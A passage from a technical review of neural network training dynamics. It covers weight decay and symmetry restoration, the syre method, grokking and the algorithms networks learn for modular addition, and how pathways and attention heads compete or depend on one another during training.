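These clocks cover the whole run, but the accuracies come from earlier checkpoints, so Das and colleagues also measured, at each epoch, how strongly accuracy on held-out images depended on the starting scale. When they plotted this dependence against the clocks, the curves for batch sizes from 16 to 256 roughly overlapped. They derived the clocks for linear networks and present them as a way to organise the results, not as a theorem about ResNets.

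#### What the measure leaves out

Das and colleagues conclude that choosing starting weights to improve final accuracy brings little benefit when training includes enough regularisation, meaning weight decay, noise and other influences that favour some solutions over others. Good starting weights would then matter mainly for keeping training stable. Their experiments support this for the effect of the starting weights' scale on test accuracy in small image networks with normalisation layers. They did not test language models.

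Initialisation memory is also an average over seeds, so it can be zero even when the seed has an effect. Two seeds could lead to different rules at every scale and still give the same average accuracy. McCoy and colleagues' BERT models had similar accuracy despite differences of this kind.

The initialisation scale can also affect out-of-distribution performance when training includes weight decay, as it did in Ali's experiments on composing operations. The timing of weight decay mattered in those experiments too, which a clock that only adds up weight decay cannot capture.

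### How training restores symmetry

Weight decay and noise can also make units equal again or shrink a unit's weights to zero. Researchers call this symmetry restoration.

Weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights, so it favours equal weights over unequal ones with the same average, unless the difference helps to fit the data. For example, if two neurons have incoming weights of 0.9 and 0.4, the squares add up to 0.97, but if both weights were 0.65, the squares would add up to only 0.845. Liu Ziyin proved in 2024 that, under certain conditions, strong enough weight decay makes symmetric weights the preferred solution. His result covers all symmetries that act like a reflection, including swapping two neurons and flipping the signs of a tanh neuron's weights.

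This changes the account of the plateau from 1995. There, a small difference Δ between two units grows at a rate k. Weight decay pulls each unit's weights towards zero at rate λ, so it shrinks their difference at the same rate:

dΔ/dt = (k − λ)·Δ.

The units separate if k is larger than λ, and merge if it is smaller. (This ignores that weight decay also moves the plateau, which changes k.) Weight decay therefore tends to remove the distinctions that the data support most weakly.

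Ersoy, Ladewig and Wiesner (2026), in *Informative Fisher Modes in Neural Networks*, study a model in which a similar threshold is exact. The target has two features, with strengths 1.2 and 0.8, and the network represents each as a product u·v. If u and v start equal, gradient flow with weight decay gives

du/dt = u·(s − λ − u²),

where s is the feature's strength. The learned strength u² settles at s − λ if λ is smaller than s, and at zero otherwise. With λ = 0.3, the network learns strengths of 0.9 and 0.5. With λ = 1, it learns 0.2 and 0, and above 1.2 it learns nothing. Increasing the penalty switches the features off from weakest to strongest, the reverse of the order in which a linear network learns them.

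Another layer turns this gradual loss into a trap. If each feature is a product of three equal weights, the equation becomes

du/dt = u²·(s − u³) − λu.

Near zero, u² is much smaller than u, so weight decay always shrinks the weights to zero. A feature with s = 1 and λ = 0.01 disappears if its weights start at 0.005, but the network learns it if they start at 0.02. The starting scale here determines whether the network learns the feature at all, and weight decay does not erase that effect. This fits a result that Ersoy and colleagues cite, that features switch on and off abruptly in linear networks with two or more hidden layers.

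#### Why noise can pull units together

Batch noise can bring neurons closer together. Two identical neurons receive the same gradient from every batch, so batch noise cannot separate them. If they differ slightly, the noise in their difference is roughly proportional to that difference.

Suppose noise multiplies the difference by 1.5 on one step and by 0.5 on the next. The average multiplier is 1, but after both steps the difference is only 0.75 times its original size. More generally, if σ²/b is the variance of the noise in the growth rate, the logarithm of the difference changes by about

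ηk − η²σ²/(2b)

per step. The units tend to merge if ησ²/(2b) is larger than k, so a large step size and a small batch both favour merging. Chen and colleagues described this in 2023 as "stochastic collapse". Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization*, likewise report that it happens when the step size is large compared with the batch size.

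Merged units lower the effective width, which can help if the task needs only a few units and the rest would fit noise. But a network can lose units it needs later, since gradient descent cannot separate units once they are exactly equal.

Noise that does not vanish at symmetric weights can also favour simple functions. In *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries*, Portilheiro, Liebana and colleagues (2026) add random noise of equal strength in every direction, train until the distribution of weights stops changing, and take the limit of very weak weight decay. The weights then spread over all the settings that compute a given function, so functions with more room around their settings become more likely.

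In a network that multiplies two numbers u and v, this effect doesn't favour any value of the product over another. But if u and v are square matrices, it favours matrices of low rank. For two-by-two matrices with the same loss, the formula makes one with singular values 1 and 0.01 about 3.8 times as likely as one with singular values 1 and 1. In ReLU networks, the effect favours inactive neurons. With some losses, almost all the probability ends up on networks whose output is close to zero, which Portilheiro and colleagues call "heat death".

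They also prove that noise eventually erases the effect of the initial weights in linear models that give each input its own chain of weights. The distribution of learned functions approaches the same limit from any initialisation that meets some mild conditions. Their error bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√(ln t), so halving its value at time 100 would take until about time 100 million, although the true error may fall faster. They acknowledge that their model leaves out some of the unevenness of batch noise, so the results do not predict how long SGD takes to erase the effect of its initialisation.

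### Removing the symmetric traps

Ziyin, Xu and Chuang propose syre, a simple method to keep networks from getting stuck in symmetric states. It draws a small random offset for each weight at the start and keeps it fixed. Weight decay then pulls each weight towards its offset instead of towards zero.

Swapping two neurons still leaves the network's output unchanged, but it now changes the penalty, because the neurons have different offsets. If the neurons become equal, the penalty pushes them apart with a force proportional to the strength of the weight decay and the size of the offsets. Under mild assumptions, random offsets provably remove every reflection symmetry from the training objective almost surely, including symmetries nobody has identified, provided there are only countably many. Some layers have a continuous family of symmetries, such as rotations. For those, the theory also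 requires the strength of weight decay to vary slightly from weight to weight, but in the experiments the offsets alone were usually enough.

In their first test, they trained a two-layer ReLU network on MNIST digits with some of its hidden neurons identical at the start. The final loss depended on how many neurons had started out different under ordinary SGD or Adam, but not with syre. Blumenfeld and colleagues had found that rounding errors could make identical features diverge, so how reliably identical neurons stay identical probably depends on details of the network and the training.

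Syre made no significant difference to a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 when the offsets were small, which suggests that symmetric traps were not limiting accuracy there. It helped more in settings where researchers had already seen networks lose capacity.

In one experiment, a ResNet-18 learned from CIFAR-100 photographs without labels, by making its outputs similar for altered copies of the same image. Practitioners usually discard the last layer of such a network because the layer before it is more useful. About 70% of the directions in the last layer's features carried almost no information in the ordinary network, compared with none in the network trained with syre. Syre raised the accuracy of a simple classifier using these features from 22.2% to 32.5%, compared with 46.8% for the earlier layer of the ordinary network. Ziyin and colleagues attribute about half of the gap between the layers to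 symmetry, but by these figures the improvement is closer to 40% of the gap.

In another experiment, a small image network learned ten versions of MNIST in turn, each with its pixels rearranged differently. The ordinary network gradually used fewer independent features and became less accurate, while the network with syre kept its features and accuracy. The same thing happened when a network controlled a simulated walking robot on ground whose friction kept changing. In that experiment, which used five seeds, syre also did better than ordinary weight decay.

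These results fit the idea that symmetry caused the loss of capacity, but they do not rule out other causes. Syre removes symmetry by moving the target of weight decay away from zero, which could also help by keeping useful weights from shrinking. Ziyin and colleagues do not recommend removing every symmetry, since a network without any may have too much capacity and overfit.

### Does symmetry explain learning in stages?

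In *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems*, Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2025) go further and propose that changes of symmetry are the main cause of three patterns in neural networks: they learn in sudden stages, the complexity of what they learn matches the task, and their deeper layers represent more abstract features.

A network that starts with symmetric weights provably trains like a smaller network, so leaving a symmetric state makes more complex functions available. The researchers hypothesise that this accounts for most learning in stages. To support this, they trained a student network from small weights on a teacher network's outputs and recorded when the distance between each pair of neurons passed a threshold. Those moments coincided with the periods when the loss fell fastest.

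That is what the hypothesis predicts, but the timing does not show which change caused the other. If neurons start with tiny weights, those weights must grow for the neurons to learn, and differences between the neurons will usually grow at the same time. The two kinds of growth could coincide even if the structure of the data determined when each stage began.

The evidence on complexity is also indirect. Two image transformers, with about 80 million and 300 million weights, had similar amounts of symmetry in their attention layers after training on ImageNet. This fits the idea that the task, rather than the size of the network, determines how many different units remain.

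The researchers also conjecture that regularisation sets a minimum distance between any two neurons that remain different. If so, because weight decay keeps all the weights within a limited region, only a limited number of different neurons could fit in a layer, however wide it was. They have proved this only in a special case.

Earlier results suggest that an architecture's symmetries are not enough to explain learning in stages. Zhang, Saxe and Latham found that plateaus fade as the starting weights get larger, even though the architecture has the same symmetries at every scale. They also concluded that tanh networks, which have symmetries too, probably do not move from saddle to saddle in general. The hypothesis is consistent with the effect of scale, because large random weights start far from any symmetric state, but much of the explanation then depends on the starting weights.

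In the two-feature model, the data also affects which features survive weight decay. Both features have the same architectural symmetries, but one survives stronger weight decay because their strengths differ (1.2 and 0.8). Ersoy and colleagues therefore distinguish an architecture's symmetries from what they call contingent symmetries, which are freedoms that remain because part of the task does not yet affect the loss. If only the first feature affects the loss, the network can represent the second at any strength without changing the loss. Once the second feature matters too, that freedom disappears, but a larger u can still be offset by a smaller v in each product u·v.

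Researchers who look for symmetry breaking by counting the directions in which the loss has stopped being flat could mistake an effect of weight decay for a newly learned feature. Weight decay makes the loss curve upwards along the direction that trades u against v, even though moving that way does not change the function. Ersoy and colleagues establish their results for linear networks and propose ways to test the idea in nonlinear ones.

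A direct test of the 2025 hypothesis would remove a network's symmetries, keep its starting weights and data the same, and check whether it still learned in stages. Existing experiments come close. Ziyin and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lim and colleagues in which saddle points seemed to disappear from the paths between solutions once the symmetries were removed. But researchers draw these paths between networks that are already trained, and training may not follow them.

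## From 2022: delayed generalisation and the algorithms found for modular addition

Most of the experiments so far judged networks soon after they had fitted their training data. Power, Burda and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Grokking* (2022) that this can be far too early. They trained small transformers that soon answered every training question correctly but did no better than chance on new ones. After up to a thousand times more training, the same networks answered the new questions correctly too. They called this delayed generalisation grokking.

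The questions came from arithmetic tables. In addition modulo 97, the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 97, so 60 + 50 gives 13. Each number has its own token, so the network's input contains no digits, and it has to learn from the examples how the numbers are related.

The best-known run used division modulo 97, where x/y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y. The network trained on half of the 9,312 possible problems. Its training accuracy was close to 100% in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half stayed near chance until about step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to reach the same level.

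Power and colleagues used no weight decay in that run, to emphasise the delay. On a related task, combining reorderings of five objects, a network trained with weight decay needed less than half as much data as with most of the other changes they tried. Pulling the weights towards their starting values instead of towards zero also helped, though less.

The delay grew sharply as the training set shrank. When the training set contained 25% to 30% of the questions in the reordering task, removing another 1% of the data made the median time to generalise 40% to 50% longer. With much more data, training and test accuracy tended to rise together. On a few operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network never generalised in the time allowed, even when trained on 95% of the questions.

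### Large starting weights and late features

In Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, the explanation begins with the size of the starting weights. The researchers proposed that the solutions that generalise have weights of moderate overall size. A network that starts with larger weights first finds a nearby solution that fits only the training data, and weight decay then slowly shrinks the weights into the right range. If their overall size starts at w0 and has to fall to wc, and weight decay has strength λ, the wait is

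t = (1/λ)·ln(w0/wc).

To test this, they multiplied a network's standard starting weights by a constant α and trained it on 100 examples labelled by a teacher network. With α = 0.5, it generalised quickly whatever the weight decay. With α = 2, it failed to generalise without weight decay, generalised late with a little, and sooner with more. The time to generalise was inversely proportional to the weight decay, as the formula predicts, while the time to fit the training data did not change.

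Large starting weights also delayed generalisation on more ordinary tasks when the training set was small. With α = 6 and 1,000 film reviews, a network fitted its training data within about 100 steps but began to generalise only at about step 1,000. With α = 3, a network that predicted a property of molecules improved suddenly on new molecules at around step 10,000. That network had no weight decay, so the formula cannot explain its delay.

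Liu and colleagues also nearly removed the delay in modular addition by giving a one-layer transformer smaller starting weights and holding their overall size at 0.8 times the standard value throughout training. They made both changes together, so the result does not show how much the smaller starting weights contributed. In an ordinary run, the weights grew while the network memorised its data and later shrank to below their starting size, so training itself produced some of the excess size that weight decay had to remove.

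Weight size alone cannot fully explain delayed generalisation. Multiplying all the weights of a typical ReLU network by the same positive number rescales its outputs but leaves the highest-scoring answer the same, so the same classifier can have large or small weights. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) raise this objection in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* and argue that the path training takes is what matters. Large starting weights first lead to a lazy fit, in which the network keeps its random features, and weight decay later prevents the network from maintaining that fit.

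Under weight decay, the scale of the weights after time t is about α·e^(−λt). While this number is large, training stays lazy. The scale reaches 1 at

t = (1/λ)·ln α.

From then on, the network has to change its features to keep fitting the data. Lyu and colleagues proved that this switch is sharp for very large α. At 99% of this time the network still computes the lazy solution, and by 101% it can already have reached a solution that fits the data with the smallest possible weights, at least locally. The proof assumes that the network's initial output is zero and that the network is smooth, which excludes ReLU networks.

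Their experiment used a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units, trained on 40% of the additions modulo 97. The network fitted the training data within a million steps and needed about ten times as many to generalise. Increasing α from 1 to 100 further delayed the jump in test accuracy.

By this formula, making the starting weights ten times larger adds 2.3/λ to the wait, because larger weights take longer to shrink. The length of Saad and Solla's plateau is also logarithmic, but that delay is the time small differences take to grow.

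The solution a network reaches later in training can be worse than the earlier one. Lyu and colleagues trained a model similar to the one Woodworth and colleagues had solved, in which small starting weights favour sparse rules. Test accuracy rose late in training when the true rule used only three inputs. When the data suited the lazy solution, test accuracy stayed perfect for a long time and then fell suddenly, which they call "misgrokking".

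Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, also attribute the delay to the network first fitting the data lazily and only later learning features, but they dispute that the weights have to shrink. They trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 23 without weight decay, and it generalised late even though its weights grew throughout training.

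Kumar and colleagues controlled laziness by multiplying the network's output, rather than its starting weights, by α. They also divided the learning rate (the step size) by α² so that α would not affect how fast the output changed at the start of training. Larger values of α lengthened the delay. In a one-layer transformer that learned modular addition, the delay disappeared at α = 0.15.

Their explanation also requires that the network's initial features suit the task badly and that the training set be neither too small nor too large. To learn a quadratic function of D inputs, a lazy network needs on the order of D² examples, while one that learns features needs on the order of D. With 100 inputs and roughly 100 to 10,000 examples, the lazy fit therefore fails on new data, but feature learning can still succeed. Initial features that suited the task worse led to a longer delay but a lower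 final test loss, because the network had to replace them.

### More than one cause of delay

Later research supports parts of this account. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) divides the training of a two-layer network into three stages. First, the output layer fits the data using the hidden layer's random features. The gradient reaching the hidden units then contains information about the right answers, and each unit learns a feature independently. Finally, the units begin to affect one another, and the gradient shifts towards features the network still lacks.

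After the first stage, the gradient reaching the hidden layer is proportional to the weight decay when the weight decay is small, so without weight decay almost no gradient remains to drive the later stages. In Tian's experiments on addition modulo 71, averaged over 15 seeds, networks with a weight decay of 0.0002 generalised late, and networks without weight decay did not generalise. Under the same theory, there can be a useful gradient early on, before the output layer has finished fitting the data, which may be how some networks generalise without weight decay. Starting the output layer at zero strengthened this early gradient and, in deeper networks with little data, made learning up to ten times faster.

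The effect of output scaling is less clear in transformers. Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, repeated the scaling experiment with a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. Larger values of α again delayed generalisation when they divided the learning rate by α², but made it happen sooner when they kept the learning rate constant.

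The α² rule, which divides the learning rate by α², suits plain gradient descent on squared error, but this transformer used AdamW and a classification loss. AdamW divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients, which cancels most of the effect of α. The rule therefore changes the size of the steps. It also changes the strength of weight decay, because AdamW multiplies weight decay by the learning rate. At α = 0.15, both become about 44 times larger, and either change alone would speed up generalisation.

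Singh and colleagues also found that the transformer's features changed continuously, and they conclude that it learned features throughout training instead of starting lazily. This is good evidence that the features were not completely fixed, but it does not show whether the early fit depended on the changes. Architecture also had a large effect. Rescaling the signals to a standard size just before the layer of hidden neurons shortened the delay the most, while rescaling them only where attention computes its queries and keys prevented the network from generalising within 10,000 epochs.

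The size of the weights may have seemed so important because larger weights make each training step smaller relative to the weights, as in the image networks with batch normalisation. In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) held the size of the weights fixed and varied the learning rate in a transformer that learned addition modulo 117 from 20% of the pairs. They report that raising the learning rate again could trigger generalisation at any point in training.

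In all these experiments, changing one setting tends to change others. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) separates the causes in a model that can be solved mathematically. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1. One input equals εy, so it always reveals the label, but the signal is weak if ε is small. The other d inputs are random numbers unrelated to the label. The model multiplies the informative input by the product of two weights, u·v, and each random input by a single weight.

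The single weights change quickly and fit much of the training data by chance. The product uv starts small and grows slowly, as a component does in a two-layer linear network. With n examples, more than d, and no weight decay, the time to reach a given test accuracy is about

T = [ln((1 − θ0)/θ0) + ln(δ/(1 − δ))] / [2ε(1 − d/n)].

Here θ0 is the informative input's initial contribution to the output, εuv, and δ is the contribution needed for the target accuracy.

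With 400 examples, 360 random inputs and ε = 0.01, a test accuracy of 95% requires δ = 0.83. The wait is about 3,100 units of time if θ0 = 0.01 and about 4,250 if θ0 = 0.001. With θ0 = 0.01, adding weight decay of 0.0001 lengthens the wait to about 3,900. If the weight decay is 0.001 instead, the model never reaches 95%.

Smaller starting weights and stronger weight decay therefore lengthen the delay in this model, whereas Liu and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues found that they shorten it. One mechanism is not enough to explain both results. In each case, the network can fit its data quickly using features that do not generalise, and a slower process later produces features that do. That process can be the decay of large weights or the growth of small ones, so a late rise in test accuracy is not evidence that a network started with large weights or trained lazily.

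### Adding by rotation

Modular addition is also useful to study because researchers can work out how a trained network does it. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues found that a transformer had learned to represent numbers as positions on a circle and add them by rotation.

On a twelve-hour clock, for example, each hour is a turn of 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. Adding these angles gives 420 degrees, which is the same position as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock, the time five hours after 9 o'clock.

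The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle instead of the angle itself. For 9 these are 0 and −1, and for 5 they are −0.87 and 0.5. The standard formulas for adding angles give

cos(A + B) = cos A·cos B − sin A·sin B = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(A + B) = sin A·cos B + cos A·sin B = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87.

These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and this position. The score is 1 for 2 o'clock and 0.87 for 1 and 3 o'clock.

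With 97 numbers on the circle, neighbours are much closer together, and the right answer scores only 0.002 higher than the next best. Networks therefore use several circles at once. On a circle with frequency k, each step from one number to the next is k times as large, so neighbours on one circle can be far apart on another. Adding the scores from frequencies 1 and 22 gives 2 for the right answer and 1.80 for the next best, a gap about a hundred times wider.

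#### Clock and pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that networks can also use these circles in another way, which they called the pizza algorithm. It starts by averaging the two points, which requires only addition. The method of adding angles, which they called the clock algorithm, needs products such as cos A·cos B. Ordinary attention can provide these products.

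The average of the points for 9 and 5 is (−0.43, −0.25), which lies at 210 degrees, halfway between them. The average for 12 and 2, which have the same sum, lies opposite, at 30 degrees. All pairs with this sum have averages on the line through these two points and the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, and the lines cut the circle into slices like a pizza. To find the answer, the network only needs to identify the line that the average lies on, which simple nonlinear units can do.

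The pizza algorithm fails on a circle when the two numbers are opposite each other. For 12 and 6, the average is the centre of the circle, where all the lines meet, so it contains no information about the answer. More generally, the length of the average is |cos((A − B)/2)|, and the scores shrink with it, so the network has to rely on other frequencies for pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle. This dependence on the difference between the two numbers distinguishes the pizza algorithm from the clock algorithm, whose scores depend only on their sum.

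Attention was one of the main influences on which algorithm a network learned. Transformers with ordinary attention tended to learn the clock algorithm, while those whose heads had to weight both numbers equally tended to learn the pizza algorithm. Some networks used both at once. Gning and Dohmatob cite the experiment as evidence that changing either the starting weights or the architecture can lead to a different algorithm.

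McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that these solutions are versions of a single abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a few remainders can identify a number. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Similarly, each frequency narrows down the possible answers until only one is left. The number of frequencies a network needs then grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

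The two papers differ mainly in how much detail they count as part of the algorithm. Clock and pizza networks both combine evidence from several circles, so they are alike at the level McCracken and colleagues describe. But they produce different scores for the same pair of numbers and have the lowest confidence on different pairs, so the distinction still matters for predicting where a network will fail.

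#### Which frequencies a network learns

When the modulus is prime, modular addition itself doesn't favour one frequency over another. If we rename every number n as 22n modulo 97, all the sums remain correct, but frequency 22 becomes frequency 1. The network's inputs are arbitrary tokens, which carry no information about which naming we used.

Tian's theory leads to a similar conclusion. Tian proved that hidden units that square their input can each settle only on a single frequency during the independent stage. When the modulus is odd and the training set contains every addition, all frequencies are equally good. A unit's random starting weights should therefore decide which frequency it learns, so different seeds should lead to different sets of frequencies. When the training set is partial, the choice of examples can also influence which frequency a unit learns.

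Two networks with different frequencies give different scores to wrong answers, so reordering the units of one would not turn it into the other. But both can use the same algorithm and get every sum right, so the difference in frequencies is weak evidence that they have learned different rules.

### The order of the examples

The order of the training data may also determine the frequencies. LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, trained networks on addition modulo 9,973 using 0.3% of the possible pairs, or about 300,000 examples. The runs differed only in the order of the examples.

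Two of the orders stayed the same in every epoch. One was designed to promote a useful feature, and the other was random. Networks trained with these orders reached 99.5% test accuracy within 487 and 659 epochs. With a new random order each epoch, the usual practice, accuracy was 0.30% after 5,000 epochs. A fourth order, designed to be harmful, prevented the network from learning.

The order of training examples can matter because each step changes the weights used to compute the next gradient. Suppose a single weight w starts at 0, example A has the loss ½(w − 1)² and example B has the loss (w + 1)². With a step size of 0.1, training on A and then B leaves w at −0.12, while training on B and then A leaves it at −0.08. LeDoux argues that these small differences mostly cancel out when the order keeps changing but can accumulate when it repeats.

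The networks that generalised also used circles, and their main frequency matched a pattern in the order of the examples. This frequency was the same for every seed LeDoux tried, despite different starting weights and different samples of pairs. In this setup, the data order therefore determined the main frequency, which would normally be expected to depend on the starting weights.

LeDoux is an independent researcher and tested only a small number of seeds, so the result needs replication. The explanation is also less certain than the difference in accuracy. By LeDoux's measure, effects of order made up about 85% of the gradient's size with all four orders, including the two that failed. The successful runs must therefore have differed in the direction of those effects, or in something else about repeating an order. The experiments that found similar effects from starting weights and data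 order compared only random orders, not ones designed to favour a particular solution.

### Delayed and steady learning

Even if a network can reach the same accuracy early or late, the delay might affect what it learns. In *Same features, different encodings*, a 2025 conference talk, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and Stapleton compared networks with and without the delay on three tasks: modular addition, MNIST digits, and classifying the states of a simulated magnet. For each task they trained some networks that generalised after a long delay and others whose training and test performance improved together.

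The networks learned the same features by both routes. In the magnet task, for example, they learned to calculate the magnet's energy. But some networks encoded these features up to ten times more efficiently than others. Two networks can therefore learn the same features and give the same answers while using very different amounts of their capacity to represent those features.

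## From 2022: studying training as the training of separate parts

Networks that learn modular addition develop identifiable parts, such as the circles for different frequencies. Perhaps researchers could explain training by following each part separately, then combining the results. They would need to identify the parts, predict how each one learns alone, and reconstruct the full training run from those predictions. The last step is usually the hardest, because parts that train together change one another's gradients.

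The deep linear networks studied in 2013 meet all three requirements, but only because their components learn independently. Since 2022, researchers have looked for similar explanations of networks whose parts interact.

### Pathways that compete for the same error

Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, extended the linear theory to networks with gates, which turn connections on or off for each example. They set the gates in advance, so training changes only the weights.

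A network that is otherwise linear can compute nonlinear functions if it has suitable gates. For example, a gated network with four pathways, each active on one of the four possible input pairs, can compute whether two binary inputs differ, which no linear network can do. On this task, the loss predicted for the gated network closely matched the loss of ReLU networks with small starting weights.

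A pathway is a route from an input to an output along a series of connections. Each connection has a matrix of weights, and the theory tracks how strongly each matrix carries one component of the data. If B_e is this strength for connection e, gradient flow gives

τ·dB_e/dt = Σ_p B_(p∖e)·[S(p) − Σ_j B_j·D(j, p)].

The first sum covers every pathway p that passes through connection e. B_(p∖e) is the product of the strengths of the other connections on p, and τ sets the unit of time. S(p) is the correlation between inputs and correct outputs over the examples where p is active, so it is larger for pathways that are active on more examples. The second sum covers every pathway j that leads to the same output as p. B_j is the product of all the connection strengths along j, and D(j, p) is the correlation between the inputs of j and p over the examples where both are active.

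The bracketed term is the error that remains for pathway p to correct. Pathways race in the sense that once one has corrected most of the error, the others have little left to learn.

Suppose half the examples come from context A and half from context B, and the correct output equals the input in both. Each context has a private pathway that is active only there, while a shared pathway is active in both. Each pathway has two connections of equal strength. Let a be the overall strength of the shared pathway and b that of each private one. For inputs of average squared size 1, the equation becomes

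da/dt = 2a(1 − a − b) and db/dt = b(1 − a − b).

The shared pathway learns twice as fast because it learns from twice as many examples. Any combination with a + b = 1 fits the data perfectly, so the starting strengths a0 and b0 determine which one training reaches. The two equations imply that a/a0 = (b/b0)² throughout training. The table shows the result for three starts, along with the network's output for an input of 1 in a new context C, where the correct output is also 1. Context C has its own private pathway, which starts at the same strength as the other private pathways and never trains.

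| Shared start | Private start | Final shared | Final private | Output in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.83 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.18 |

When the pathways start small and equal, the shared pathway contributes nearly all of the output, and the network generalises well to C. When they start larger, the private pathways have less growing to do, so they contribute more. If the private pathways also start much larger than the shared one, they contribute most of the output despite learning more slowly.

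The private pathways could have solved the task without the shared pathway. Starting from 0.001, each would have reached half strength at t = 6.9 if trained alone, compared with t = 3.5 for the shared pathway. When trained together with the shared pathway, they never exceed 0.03. The speeds of the separate parts correctly predict which pathway becomes strongest here, but the final strengths also depend on how the parts reduce each other's error.

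Saxe and colleagues tested a larger version in which the network had to learn to send information from any of several input sources to any of several output destinations. In one experiment, they used seven of each and trained the network on 28 of the 49 routes. The network also handled the 21 untrained routes perfectly, because information from every source passed through the same hidden layer.

Sharing speeds up learning. With ten sources and ten destinations, the hidden layer's growth rate is 100 times higher if all 100 routes share it than if each route has its own. Networks reliably learned shared solutions once training included about 40% of the routes. The same proportion was enough in tests that combined transformations of CIFAR-10 photographs or MNIST digits, with up to 10,000 routes. Networks with large starting weights, however, fitted only the routes in the training data, as expected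 from lazy training.

The gates contribute a lot to this success, since they already connect the right source to the right destination. In a ReLU network, each neuron's own weights determine when it is active, so the pathways change during training and nobody can list them in advance. As in the 2013 theory, the equations are exact only for special starting weights, but they are approximately correct for small random ones.

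### Parts that multiply each other

Pathways add their contributions together, so one can solve a task without the others. Other parts multiply their contributions, so none is useful alone. For example, an attention head that finds the right position in a text doesn't improve the output unless it also copies the right information from there.

Jermyn and Shlegeris argued in 2022 that sudden drops in the loss often come from several parts that depend on one another in this way. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, extended their toy model to three parts. In its simplest form, the network outputs the product a·b·c and the target is 1. With half the squared error as the loss, gradient flow gives

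da/dt = bc(1 − abc),

and similar equations for b and c. Because the gradient for a contains the product bc, a hardly changes while b and c are small.

We can now fix some factors at their final value of 1 and train the others. If b and c are fixed, da/dt = 1 − a, and the error shrinks exponentially from the start. If only c is fixed and a and b start equal, each follows da/dt = a(1 − a²), which is slow at first. If none is fixed and all three start equal, da/dt = a²(1 − a³), which is slower still. The table shows how long the product takes to reach one half.

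| Factors held fixed | Others start at 0.1 | Others start at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| One | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| None | 9.1 | 99.1 |

The smaller start matters most when all three factors have to be learned. Rawal and DeWeese found this pattern for one, two and three layers with small starting weights.

With three factors starting at 0.1, the loss falls only from 0.499 to 0.492 in the first five units of time, because training begins near a saddle point. Moving all three factors a small distance ε from zero lowers the loss by about ε³, compared with ε² for two factors. As the factors grow, each one increases the others' gradients, and the loss drops quickly.

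Measuring one factor during ordinary training would not show how it learns alone. After five units of time, a has reached only 0.2 in the full model, but it would have reached 0.99 with b and c already in place. In the full model, a changes little for a long time and then jumps suddenly, even though it learns smoothly on its own.

### The heads of an induction circuit

Singh and colleagues used this idea to study how transformers learn to copy patterns. Each training sequence contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again. For example, if the sequence is A, 0, B, 1, A, the correct answer is 0. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so the network had to find the earlier A and copy the label after it, rather than memorise that A goes with 0.

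An induction circuit does this with attention heads in two layers. In the first layer, a previous-token head adds information about each character to the position of the label that follows it. In the second layer, an induction head finds the label whose position holds information matching the final character, and copies that label to the output.

The network had two layers of eight heads and no hidden neurons. The training data used 50 characters and five labels, which gave 78,400 sequences. At first the network learned to choose one of the two labels in the sequence, so it was right half the time. After a plateau, the loss dropped suddenly and accuracy rose to 99.99%. The network also did well on characters it had not seen and on new pairs of labels.

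All eight second-layer heads showed some induction behaviour by then. Removing the strongest, head 3, lowered accuracy to around 98%, while removing any other single head hardly affected it. Keeping head 3 and removing the other seven also gave around 98%. The heads were redundant, so removing them one at a time could wrongly suggest that seven of them were useless.

#### Training one head at a time

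The researchers then trained eight networks from the same starting weights, each with only one second-layer head switched on. Every network learned the task almost perfectly, so one head was enough to find a solution, but the full network learned faster with all eight.

Head 3 learned fastest when trained alone. In the full network, it developed first and became the strongest, which fits the idea of a race. The order in which the other heads developed in the full network did not match how fast they learned alone. Head 1 developed second and became the second strongest, but it was the third slowest when trained alone. Training head 3 with each of the other heads in turn brought the loss close to the full network's curve, but still did not reproduce the order in which the full network's heads developed.

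Singh and colleagues repeated the comparison from five sets of starting weights. Heads that learned quickly when trained alone tended to be stronger in the full network. However, a head's strength was more closely related to its accuracy when the other heads were switched off after training.

The later heads may learn to correct head 3's mistakes, but the evidence is mixed. On its own, head 3 got 1,553 of the training sequences wrong. The other heads mostly did worse than usual on these too, which suggests that those sequences were harder. But when the researchers gave every head a perfect attention pattern, so that only copying could go wrong, heads 1 and 5 made almost no mistakes on the two labels that head 3 was worst at copying.

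#### Clamping

To look for smaller parts, Singh and colleagues fixed chosen activations at set values throughout training, which they call clamping. The rest of the network then learned as if the clamped part were already finished. They used only head 3 in the second layer and divided the circuit's work into three jobs:

- carrying information forward from the previous token, in the first layer
- matching the final character to the right label
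- copying that label to the output

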